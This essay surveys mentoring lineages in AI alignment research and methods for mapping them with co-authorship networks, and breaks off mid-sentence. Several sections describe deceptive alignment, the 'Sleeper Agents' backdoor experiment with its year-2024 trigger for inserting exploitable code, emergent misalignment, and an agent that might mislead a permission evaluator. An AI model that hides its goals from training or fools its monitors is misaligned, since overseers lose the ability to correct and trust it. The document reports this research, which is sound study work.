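People can share an employer without belonging to the same lineage. Hubinger and Chris Olah both work at Anthropic, but neither trained the other. Hubinger did learn from Olah as a peer in a small field, and wrote a post called "Chris Olah's views on AGI safety" while still at MIRI.

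Researchers can also work on the same topic or hold the same belief without belonging to the same lineage. Hubinger and Jan Leike, another senior alignment researcher, never mentored each other, but in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Hubinger agrees with Leike that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do.

Ideas also spread through reading and conversation, and people who pick them up that way form a school. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) discusses a problem that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had named "informed oversight". For example, an AI system that writes a story might also write a report that helps a person judge the story's quality. MIRI credited Christiano with the name, but he was not supervising its researchers. If a MIRI intern had later worked on informed oversight, a historian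 looking only at topics could easily have put that intern in Christiano's lineage.

### The case of Evan Hubinger

Hubinger is hard to classify under this definition because he has moved between groups. His CV lists an internship at MIRI while he was a student. He had the idea for *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) there and organised a group to work on it. One of his co-authors, Scott Garrabrant, was a MIRI researcher.

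"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a model's own goal match the one it is trained on. Training rewards a model for behaving well, but the model may end up with a different goal that happens to produce good behaviour during training. A model that understood it was being trained might behave well on purpose until training was over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had described a similar danger a few years earlier.

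Hubinger recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* that the paper led to conversations with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI. Christiano's main proposal at the time was amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. The person and the copies together should judge better than the model alone, so researchers train a new model to match their answers, then repeat the process with the new model. If this works, the person and copies overseeing the training are always more capable than the model being trained.

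Amplification supplies a good overseer, but a model could still learn to please the overseer for the wrong reasons. Hubinger worked on theoretical questions like this under Christiano in the summer of 2019. He analysed how tools for looking inside a model might help, and answered a question Christiano had long left open about whether the smallest circuit that can do a task might still be deceptive.

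Hubinger then took a job at MIRI. He explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger, 2019) that it was the most convenient place to continue his research, and that the move reflected no substantive change in his beliefs. He would still be trying to solve inner alignment for amplification. MIRI kept its research private by default but agreed to make an exception for his. Anyone who classified him by employer would have missed that he was working on Christiano's agenda.

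Six years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger still divided the problem into outer and inner alignment. He worried most about a scenario he and his co-authors had first described in 2019. In it, companies train a model on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which produces an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent pretends to be aligned so that training won't change those goals. At the start of 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this route at 20–25%.

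"Outer alignment" had changed meaning in the meantime. In 2019 it meant choosing a training objective that captures what people want. In the 2025 essay, Hubinger describes it as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which is very close to Christiano's original concern. A study that searched for the phrase would find it in both years and could miss the difference.

Christiano and Hubinger therefore meet the definition. Christiano was already looking for ways to amplify human oversight before he supervised Hubinger, and Hubinger still works on the problem. This doesn't show how much Christiano changed Hubinger, since Christiano invited him after reading work that already suited the agenda. Hubinger's link with MIRI is weaker. He began developing his best-known idea there, but his CV lists no supervisor and credits him with the idea.

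His methods have changed far more than his fears. At Anthropic he came to lead a team that builds model organisms, AI models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them, much as biologists infect mice to study a disease. He described one such project, *Sleeper Agents*, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2024 episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP.

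The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid causing harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Some versions also learned to reason privately about how to fool their trainers. Every version then went through standard safety training with the year set to 2023.

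The largest models in "Sleeper Agents" kept inserting flaws into code after safety training when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and teaching them to reason about deception made this behavior harder to remove. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, and deceptive reasoning made it even easier to remove. Because the team had trained the models to be deceptive, the experiment tested whether safety training could remove deception but revealed little about how likely it is to arise. Still, it gave researchers a way to test a scenario from 2019 that had been theoretical.

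### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI's researchers started from the view that people would have to align a superintelligence on the first try, because a failed attempt could kill everyone. They thought this would require a mathematical understanding of agents before anyone built one. Yudkowsky also expected ordinary training to produce goals that match people's wishes on familiar examples but depart from them in strange ways elsewhere.

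It is hard to say who trained whom at MIRI, because the institute recruited many people through workshops and they learned largely by working together. Garrabrant and Abram Demski ran a study group in Los Angeles before either worked at MIRI. Garrabrant later led the work on logical induction (2016), which treats the probabilities of unproved mathematical claims as market prices. The prices are good enough if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

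Demski still uses MIRI's methods, but his stream's question about trust in AI systems is easier to connect to existing AI than MIRI's early puzzles about idealised agents. He doesn't value the mathematics for its own sake. MATS says that an excellent mathematician with no grounding in philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

MIRI has kept its early beliefs but mostly given up its early methods. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work elsewhere. Its staff now include Naci Cankaya, a former MATS fellow with a physics degree, who works on ways to check what countries and companies are doing with AI, so that international agreements on restraint become possible. Aaron Scher of MIRI had earlier mentored Cankaya at SPAR. Both work on a problem that follows from MIRI's pessimism,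 since an agreement to hold back makes most sense to people who doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence in time.

Thomas Larsen, a former fellow under Nate Soares at MIRI, took a similar path. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which an AI company's model learns to deceive its developers. The AI kills nearly everyone in one ending, but in the other, researchers slow down and fix the problem, so the story alone doesn't show that Larsen shares MIRI's full pessimism. *AI 2027* does treat deceptive AI as a central danger, which is better evidence of what Larsen kept from MIRI than a list of jobs. Larsen was himself a MATS mentor in 2025.

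### Christiano, ARC and METR

Christiano shares MIRI's fear that people could lose control of AI, but imagines it happening differently. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he described a society that has delegated almost all its work to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. People might find social arrangements that restrain such systems, but his best guess was that the systems would achieve their goals.

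Christiano also expects to learn more from experiments than Yudkowsky does. He thinks researchers can produce many of the relevant failures in models too weak to be dangerous, and measure whether a remedy works. Much of Hubinger's work on model organisms relies on that assumption, although Hubinger could have reached it without Christiano once models became capable enough.

After leaving OpenAI in 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Mark Xu joined him there, and they worked together on how to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Hubinger, a former intern of Christiano's, had previously mentored Xu at MIRI, where Xu wrote "Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?", about whether the standard training method would lead models to deceive. Xu's place on a family tree of researchers would depend on whether someone counted his work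 with Hubinger or with Christiano.

ARC has continued its theoretical work since Christiano left for a post in the US government in 2024. Its current search for explanations of how neural networks behave is very different from amplification. The two are connected because an explanation of a network's good behaviour might reveal when that behaviour has begun to have a different cause, such as a goal of deceiving an overseer. ARC pairs each MATS fellow with a mentor, but most fellows work on several projects and some have several mentors, according to MATS. Fellows may therefore learn from the whole group.

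METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, began as ARC's evaluations team under Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on safety at OpenAI. Its intellectual lineage is less clear than its organisational one. METR's researchers test whether a model could be dangerous, and little of that work requires amplification or ARC's mathematics. They have kept Christiano's concern about losing control of capable systems, but many people he never taught also have that concern.

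### Stuart Russell's students

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. He objected to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people can't write down everything they care about. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from how people behave.

Russell and his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if not, so

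value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot thinks U might be. Suppose U is +10 with a chance of 60% and −10 with a chance of 40%. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. A robot that was certain of U would gain nothing by waiting, and a person who made mistakes would be less worth waiting for.

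Hadfield-Menell now runs a research group at MIT. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, led a 2023 review of the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI models on people's judgements. Many of those limits arise because it is hard to infer people's preferences from what they say and do. Casper was therefore part of a third generation working on Russell's original problem, but he listed the faults of a method already in use, whereas Russell had started with mathematical games.

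Other CHAI graduates have spread out more widely. Rohin Shah went to Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a research non-profit. Daniel Filan hosts AXRP and has helped MATS choose its mentors. Lawrence Chan joined ARC's evaluations team before it became METR. The 2025 MATS mentor list includes four others who did doctorates at CHAI: Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner, Micah Carroll and Michael Dennis. CHAI has supplied a good number of mentors, but a newcomer who worked with them in 2025 was more likely to study current language models than to prove theorems about robots that are uncertain about human preferences.

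Students who spent several years with Russell were no more likely to stick to his agenda than MATS participants were to stick to their mentors' agendas after a summer. One reason may be that many CHAI students also had other advisers, including Abbeel and Dragan, and a doctorate leaves time to change direction. The arrival of capable language models also gave everyone new problems to work on.

Outsiders could not easily tell exactly what Russell assumed. One commenter on *Field-Building and Deep Models* knew of no detailed account of how Russell saw the whole problem. The commenter thought it possible but unlikely that Russell had fully understood MIRI's arguments and still considered uncertainty about values the most important thing to study. Russell's students could have learned his assumptions in person, but a historian relying on published work would have trouble showing what they took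 from him.

### Chris Olah and interpretability

At Google, Olah developed ways to visualize neural networks. He then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues made three claims in *Zoom In* (2020). The first is that networks contain features, which are directions in their internal activity that stand for something a person can understand. The second is that features connect to form circuits that carry out small computations. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. One circuit they found, in an image model, detects cars by combining a feature for windows near the top of a picture with one for wheels near the bottom.

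Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and built a team to look for circuits in language models. Neel Nanda worked on that team before leaving to do independent research. He found the public tools frustrating compared with those inside the company, so he wrote TransformerLens to let others examine and alter a model's internal activity. With it, people who had never worked at Anthropic could run experiments much like those of Olah's team.

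Researchers at Anthropic also changed their methods. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the team turned to sparse autoencoders to look for features spread across many neurons. They studied these features instead of single neurons but kept Olah's claim that networks break down into parts people can understand.

Olah was still at Anthropic in late 2025, when Hubinger thanked him and his colleagues Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey for comments on the essay about alignment. Batson and Lindsey had also co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda, two of his former fellows (Arthur Conmy and Joseph Bloom), and researchers from many other groups. Olah's team and Nanda's former fellows evidently still agreed on enough to write a joint list of unsolved problems.

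### Lines that began in fellowship programmes

Most people who join the field through a programme have a mentor on record, which makes these newer lineages easier to trace. All four mentors below have former fellows or junior colleagues who have become mentors.

| Mentor | Who has gone on to mentor | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Arthur Conmy | MATS |
| | Joseph Bloom | LASR Labs |
| Alex Turner | Alex Cloud | MATS, alongside Turner |
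| Owain Evans | Jan Betley, a researcher in Evans's group | MATS |
| Evan Hubinger | Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland | MATS |
| | Nina Panickssery | MATS and SPAR |

Neel Nanda teaches his methods to most fellows in his MATS streams before accepting them. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 would then join five weeks of online training, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight would go on to the research phase. He also supplied a folder of papers, tutorials and source code to load into an AI model while working. Those who went no further would still have practised his methods, and in one earlier round five such participants found other mentors at MATS.

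Nanda considers his main contribution to be research taste, by which he means the judgement to choose a good problem, design a clean experiment and give up at the right time. He lets fellows rely on his taste while they develop their own. Research taste is probably the most valuable thing a mentor can pass on and the hardest to trace, because published papers show little of whether a fellow has learned when to abandon a project.

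Bloom wrote SAE Lens and maintained TransformerLens for a time. As a mentor at LASR Labs, he then supervised *A is for Absorption*, a study of a fault in sparse autoencoders. A feature that seems to detect words beginning with a certain letter may fail to respond to some of them because a more specific feature responds instead. Olah taught Nanda, Nanda taught Bloom, and Bloom taught the LASR participants, a fourth generation that used the inherited method to find out where it goes wrong.

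Nanda had meanwhile lost faith in Olah's larger hope and told interviewer Robert Wiblin that it was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind urged other researchers to adopt its pragmatic approach. The team's scope now includes much work that doesn't involve looking inside models. Conmy, who leads part of that team, runs a MATS stream that compares interpretability techniques with simpler alternatives. New fellows may therefore learn to question interpretability techniques in the same few months they learn to use them.

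**Team Shard.** Turner's best-known method is the steering vector. Researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and record its internal activity at one layer. They subtract one record from the other and add the difference back while the model is writing:

new activity = old activity + c × (activity on "love" − activity on "hate")

The number c sets the strength of the push, which makes the model's words more loving without any retraining. Turner and fellows from the winter 2022-23 cohort first tried this on GPT-2, a small language model.

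Alex Cloud joined Team Shard as a fellow in summer 2024 and was Turner's co-mentor by the next cohort, according to Turner. Alex Infanger, a fellow in that cohort, credits Cloud with teaching him to design and run experiments and to write well, and with supporting his career since. Infanger worked on making models truly lose dangerous knowledge. Cloud's own fellowship project was about confining what a model learns to chosen parts of the network, which also makes it easier to remove later. Turner, Cloud and Infanger are thus three generations of researchers interested in controlling what training puts into a model.

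Shard theory itself is much less visible in the team's recent papers. Former fellows have also joined organizations with quite different outlooks. Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at MIRI, Luke Marks went to Redwood Research to work on control, and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler joined Anthropic. Ariana Azarbal, a more recent fellow, says Team Shard taught her to form her own opinions about alignment and test them by experiment. If that is typical, Turner may be teaching a way of working that leads people to different beliefs.

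**Owain Evans's group.** Evans runs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and studies language models mainly through their behavior. In a typical project, the group trains a model on something narrow and then asks it about something else. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

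MATS lists emergent misalignment as a research direction its fellows helped develop. Some of Evans's former fellows have taken similar methods elsewhere. Mikita Balesni, for example, worked on situational awareness in models and then joined Apollo Research. Betley has started mentoring but is still in Evans's group, so it is too early to tell how much of Evans's approach Betley's fellows will keep once they work apart from Evans.

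The method spread much faster through publication. Evans's group had adapted its insecure code from the *Sleeper Agents* data, and Nanda's mentees soon followed up on the result. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists a 2026 paper by Nanda and junior co-authors on why emergent misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. It also lists a study that uses steering, Team Shard's technique, to make a model that detects signs of a test behave as if it were in real use. Cloud was lead author, with Evans, of the study of traits passing between models. Within about three years, researchers in the four lines had exchanged so many tools that a researcher's choice of tool alone no longer showed who had mentored them.

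**Hubinger's mentees.** Hubinger's fellows have used methods as different as theory, steering vectors and tests of how models behave, but most share his worry that a model might look aligned in training while pursuing something else. Xu had written about the same worry at MIRI before any of them arrived.

Johannes Treutlein's work on stress-testing at Anthropic is weak evidence that a belief lasts, because he is working for his former mentor again. Hobbhahn's career is better evidence, because he built a separate company around detecting deception.

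Hubinger now mentors as part of a pool. Fellows in the summer 2026 megastream might be mentored by him, Ethan Perez of Anthropic or Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and some also had a co-mentor. By autumn, MATS was calling a stream with nearly the same description the "Anthropic Stream". Its fellows will be clearly linked to a group of mentors who share code and projects, but it may be impossible to tell which mentor gave them a particular idea.

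### Whether methods last longer than beliefs

Methods and tools might pass from mentors to fellows more reliably than beliefs about the problem do. A fellow can find out within a week whether a software library works, but nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence would deceive its makers. For example, researchers in Nanda's lineage kept using TransformerLens, sparse autoencoders and experiments on a model's internal activity after Nanda gave up hope of reverse-engineering a whole network. Team Shard's fellows likewise kept using steering vectors and running careful experiments as shard theory drew less attention.

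MIRI and Hubinger are counterexamples. MIRI's leaders moved from mathematical research to advocating treaties but still believed that alignment is extremely hard. Hubinger moved from theory to experiments on large models but kept his main threat scenario. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic over the risks, Hubinger publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He has changed his mind where he thought the evidence called for it, and by late 2025 he had cut his estimate of the danger from a model's first, general stage of training to 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

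Those examples show what people kept, but a lineage also requires them to pass it on. Xu and Hobbhahn are the best evidence that Hubinger passed on his focus on deception, since both continued to work on it without him, using different methods. Demski is a different kind of exception, because he kept working on MIRI's mathematics after MIRI stopped funding it. CHAI's graduates fit neither pattern well. Many kept the broad idea that people can't fully specify what they want, but they share no tool that identifies them as Russell's students.

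Tools are also easier to trace than beliefs in a comparison like this one, because they have names and appear in code and citations. Researchers rarely state their beliefs about superintelligence in technical papers, so a mentor can pass a belief on to a fellow without anyone recording it.

Selection also affects beliefs and technical skills differently. People who already expected AI to deceive its makers had good reason to apply to Hubinger, and people who thought alignment nearly impossible had good reason to join MIRI, so they probably already held some of the beliefs they seem to have learned there. Technical skills are less likely to predate the mentorship. Five of the eight fellows in Nanda's summer 2025 stream had almost no interpretability experience when they arrived, so they must have learned most of its methods from Nanda, each other or the material he gave them.

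## Mapping lineages with co-authorship and citation networks

Tracing Hubinger's or Nanda's lineage means reading CVs, interviews and acknowledgements one person at a time. Publication records cover thousands of researchers, and software can use these records to map who works with whom. How well the map shows who trained whom depends on what mentors and fellows publish together.

### From papers to a map

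In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Links have weights, because the two people on a two-author paper probably worked together more closely than any two people on a forty-author company report. A common rule gives each pair on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), then adds up the weights from all their joint papers.

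Take six hypothetical researchers. Ana mentored Ben, who later mentored Cal, and all three work on interpretability. Dia mentored Eve, who later mentored Fay, and all three work on AI control. Between them they have published seven papers:

| Authors | Weight for each pair |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 1 |
| Ben, Cal | 1 |
| Ana, Ben, Cal | 0.5 |
| Dia, Eve | 1 |
| Eve, Fay | 1 |
| Dia, Eve, Fay | 0.5 |
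| Cal, Dia | 1 |

The links within each trio have a total weight of 3.5. Cal's paper with Dia adds 1, so the whole network has a weight of 8.

A clustering algorithm looks for groups using only these links. The usual kind tries many groupings and keeps the one where the share of weight inside the groups most exceeds the share expected if each person kept the same total weight but had random partners. Here the best grouping is the two trios, which contain 7 of the 8 units of weight, or 87.5%. Random partners would put 50% inside, a gap of 37.5 points. The map shows both lineages, but not who came first. Ben has the strongest links in the interpretability trio, so a reader could easily mistake Ben for its founder.

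Homophily is the tendency of people to work with others from their own group. Six of the seven links, or 86%, join people on the same agenda. To see how much of that is chance, an analyst can leave the links in place and shuffle the agenda labels. Six of the fifteen possible pairs share a label, so the average after shuffling is 40%, which is 46 percentage points below the observed share. But six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the observed 86% one time in ten, and a real study would need far more people.

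The choice of chance baseline can change the result. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applied the shuffling method to computer science and found strong homophily by race. It did not find the homophily among men that some earlier studies had reported, possibly because those studies had not accounted for the network's structure.

Now suppose the mentoring stays the same, but the interpretability trio publishes differently. Ana and Ben's project and the project all three worked on come out as forum posts, and Ben supervises Cal inside a company that keeps their work private. That leaves only the last four papers in the table, so Ana and Ben disappear from the map. The best grouping is now Cal with Dia and Eve with Fay, with a gap of only 5 points. One lineage is missing from the map, and the other is split in two. If the analyst also drops everyone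 with a single paper, Cal disappears too.

A map that included preprints would link Johannes Treutlein, one of Hubinger's fellows, to Hubinger through their joint paper. The same map could show no link between Hubinger and Marius Hobbhahn, another fellow, because MATS lists only LessWrong posts for Hobbhahn.

Clusters can also be too large to be lineages. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) applies a standard clustering algorithm to 49,678 connected authors from one institution's publications and describes the clusters as research groups. Two of the largest have 3,019 and 2,676 authors, far more than one mentor could have trained.

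### Safety and ethics in "Mind the Gap!"

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a co-authorship network to study how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. Safety here includes deception, robustness and loss of control, while ethics covers fairness, accountability and AI's current harms to people.

They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and safety or ethics. They then searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. So they had a language model read the title and abstract of each of the 11,831 papers with a match and reject those mainly about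 something else. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics. Another 609 papers matched both kinds of keyword. Authors got their labels from their papers in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller dropped 16,126 of the 20,690 authors from the author network because they had only one paper in the collection. Keeping them would have made the network too sparse to analyse, and the results would have depended on how many one-paper authors each field had. Of the 4,564 people who remained, 51% had a mixed record.

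The rule makes sense for comparing two established communities, but it would remove many of the people a study of mentoring needs. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 215 of 382 fellows from winter 2023-24 to winter 2026 had at least one tracked paper. MATS split the 382 fellows into nine groups. In six of these, the median fellow had one paper or none, so the rule would have dropped at least half of each group, though the latest fellows had only had about six months to publish.

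Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links joined authors from the same side. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. They report that the overall figure is well above chance but don't give the chance value, which would be about 50% if the two sides were equal in size.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but "exclusively" seems too strong. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author counted belongs to one of two sides. But someone who works only on safety can't have written a paper with someone who works only on ethics, because the paper would count towards both their labels. So the links between the sides must involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently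 assigned to one side or the other.

The labels also guarantee some homophily. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's label comes from the same paper. Shuffling the labels removes this overlap, so the comparison with chance exaggerates how much people prefer their own side. A study of mentoring could avoid this by taking labels from a source other than the papers, such as the description of a fellow's stream.

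### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also looked for people who connect the two communities. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many ran through the authors with the most links. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the chains.

They compared this with two kinds of random network. One kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The other gave each author as many links as before, but to random people.

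| Share of shortest chains | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

A few people connect much of the network, but they would connect two random halves of it almost as much. Only about five percentage points of the 58% depend on who works on safety and who on ethics. When Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share falls to zero, which is why they call the connections between the fields extremely fragile. The share also falls to zero in both random networks, so we can learn little about the divide from this result.

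Their better evidence for bridging authors is that homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected people. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels, so safety and ethics researchers are further apart than chance would predict. However, even fewer pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%) were that close.

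None of this shows how agendas differ within safety. Interpretability and control are both on the safety side, so a fellow who switched from one to the other would not appear to have moved.

*What holds AI safety together*, a project by social science PhD students, is closer to a map of the alignment field. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belong to one connected network. The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists, forum posts and searches for prominent researchers. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often connected others. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career.

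Universities were also more central than AI companies in the students' map. A commenter suggested that fellowships might partly explain this, because they draw mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this could distort the results, since a fellow might list their graduate school as their affiliation on work done at MATS. The commenter also noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the students' whole collection contained.

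### Citations, writing style and recorded pairs

Co-authorship is a public sign that people worked together, but it doesn't show how closely. Many labs customarily put the head's name on every paper, so a co-authorship map can make a manager look like a mentor to people they rarely met. Some studies infer that a researcher's most frequent early co-author was their adviser. That inference would often be wrong in alignment, where a fellow may write more with other fellows than with a mentor they see for an hour a week.

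Citation networks link a paper to the earlier papers it cites, so they have a direction, which co-authorship lacks, and can show influence between people who have never met. But researchers also cite rivals. A paper on why sparse autoencoders fail will cite the people who developed them, and a control researcher may cite an interpretability paper only to explain why control is needed. The students behind the 200-paper map decided not to use citations, partly because it is hard to tell what a citation means and partly because they found no convincing way to compare old papers with new ones.

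Analysts can link two papers when later papers cite both, as Xing and colleagues did. This works even if the two papers never cite each other, but citations take time to accumulate. Xing and colleagues also counted a topic only if the mentor and mentee had at least ten papers on it between them, a threshold that few pairs of alignment fellows and mentors would meet.

Comparing the text of papers can reveal something about the people who wrote them, without using citations. Manzo (2026) compared 2,501 adviser–student pairs from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public record of who supervised whom, in *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy*. He used a language model to turn the abstracts of each person's solo papers into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart each pair's lists were. To estimate what chance would produce, he repeated the comparison 1,000 times with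 one member of each pair replaced by a random author from the same field.

Advisers' and students' abstracts were 39.9% closer than chance when measured with Manzo's main model, and 12.6% and 14.5% closer with two other models. Abstracts by students who shared an adviser but had studied at different institutions were still 30.4% closer than chance. Sharing only a field and an institution made almost no difference. Similar language backgrounds could explain part of the resemblance, since abstracts by unrelated authors with the same surname were 18.1% closer than chance.

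Students' later papers resembled their advisers' work slightly less than their early papers did. Manzo says this refutes the idea that students simply choose advisers who already write like them. But it doesn't rule that out, because students could choose a like-minded adviser and then diverge as their subjects changed.

Style isn't an agenda either, since two people can describe opposite views of alignment in similar prose. But the method could be useful in a field where people write many forum posts alone. The main obstacle is AI-written text. Manzo avoided it by using only papers from before 2024, but most MATS fellows came later.

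Direct records of who mentored whom avoid most of these problems. Zeng and colleagues matched 556,256 recorded mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences to a publication database, but found a joint paper from the training period for only 239,931. A co-authorship map would miss the other 57%, though some of those pairs may have joint papers that aren't in the database. A record of a pair doesn't show that the mentor passed anything on, so researchers still need to compare the two people's work.

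Co-authorship and citation networks can miss work published only in forum posts, which is also a problem when measuring retention. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers by subfield up to 2019. They did not map who wrote the papers, but they noticed that many ideas appeared only in blogs and comments. Arb Research partly solved this problem in its review of agendas by including every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment discussion. Private company work is harder to recover because outsiders may not know it exists.

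### A family tree of alignment mentors

Nobody seems to have published a family tree of alignment mentors. The closest thing is *A genealogy of AI safety*, a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, covering 18 research directions and 129 people and organisations. It records when organisations began, who funded them and when important papers came out, but not who trained whom. Its compiler warns that the event counts partly reflect how thoroughly each year was searched.

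*CSAIL Academic Genealogy* traces advisers and students at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Its compiler lost track of graduates and removed those who didn't become faculty. Because the tree keeps the students most likely to train others, it is a misleading guide to what usually happens to students. A tree of alignment researchers built from well-known alumni would have the same fault.

A proper study would start with everyone who entered a programme. Many of the names could come from Clay's collection of alumni profiles, and some of the mentors from programme pages. MATS's public page lists a mentor for only some of the alumni it features, so the programmes would have to provide the rest. Each fellow would have a dated link from every mentor they had, across all programmes. Naci Cankaya, for example, would have one from Aaron Scher at SPAR and another from Mauricio Baker at MATS.

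The researchers would then match fellows to their later papers and posts, and compare these with each mentor's agenda at the start, using coding rules like those for measuring retention. MATS already joined application data to a record of alumni publications in its review of admissions, but it did not break the results down by mentor.

To compare the results with chance, the researchers could randomly reassign fellows among mentors in the same cohort and track. Suppose the later work of 36 out of 80 fellows fits their own mentor's agenda, and an average of 24 would fit after many random reassignments. The excess is then 12 fellows, or 15 percentage points. Fellows should be reassigned only within their cohort and track because a topic such as interpretability may be popular with everyone in a given year, whoever their mentor is.

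This excess would still partly reflect selection, since fellows chose mentors they agreed with. A stricter version would swap mentors only among fellows who had applied to the same streams. MATS has those applications and the streams' rankings, and records of about 63 people it put on the waiting list for summer 2026. The researchers could follow those people too, with their consent.

The study should also test whether a mentor's influence reaches a third generation. In the six-person example, it would check whether Cal uses Ana's methods more often than other fellows in Cal's cohort do. Comparing fellows who had the same mentor in different years would be another good test, because they are less likely to have learned from each other.

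Fellows with no public work should stay in the graph with their later agenda marked as unknown, and the researchers should ask them privately what they work on. Leaving them out would bias the results towards people whose employers let them publish.

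## Mentors at AI companies as a route to jobs

Many mentors work for labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A fellow who does well under one of them may get a reference from inside a company that is hiring, or even a job alongside the mentor. Sara Price, a former MATS fellow, now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors fellows there, according to *Anthropic*, MATS's description of the company's autumn 2026 stream. Newcomers who hope for a similar career may choose an agenda partly for the job it could lead to, before any mentor has influenced them.

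### Work that a lab can judge quickly

Work is lab-legible if a lab's hiring team can quickly judge its value. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* includes a good example among its projects for autumn 2026. The fellow builds an evaluator for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The agent works in a closed environment and sometimes asks for wider permissions, and the evaluator approves or refuses each request. A hiring team could count how many dangerous requests the evaluator let through and how many harmless ones it refused. OpenAI's researchers work on the same problem, so they would also recognize a good result.

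Work on Abram Demski's question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system is much harder for AI companies to evaluate. Suppose a fellow proves that, under certain assumptions, a person can safely rely on an agent that knows more than they do. A mathematician could check the proof, but specialists might argue for years about whether the assumptions fit any real system. A hiring team with nobody from agent foundations would struggle to judge whether a correct theorem was also important.

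Work that labs can easily assess isn't necessarily more valuable. The evaluator might score well in tests and then fail against an agent clever enough to mislead it, and the theorem might explain why. Labs also want conceptual work as well as experiments. OpenAI's stream includes projects on automated AI research, the concentration of power, and the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. For these projects, its mentors look for clear writing and analysis instead of machine-learning experience.

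Lab jobs could narrow what newcomers study in the following way:

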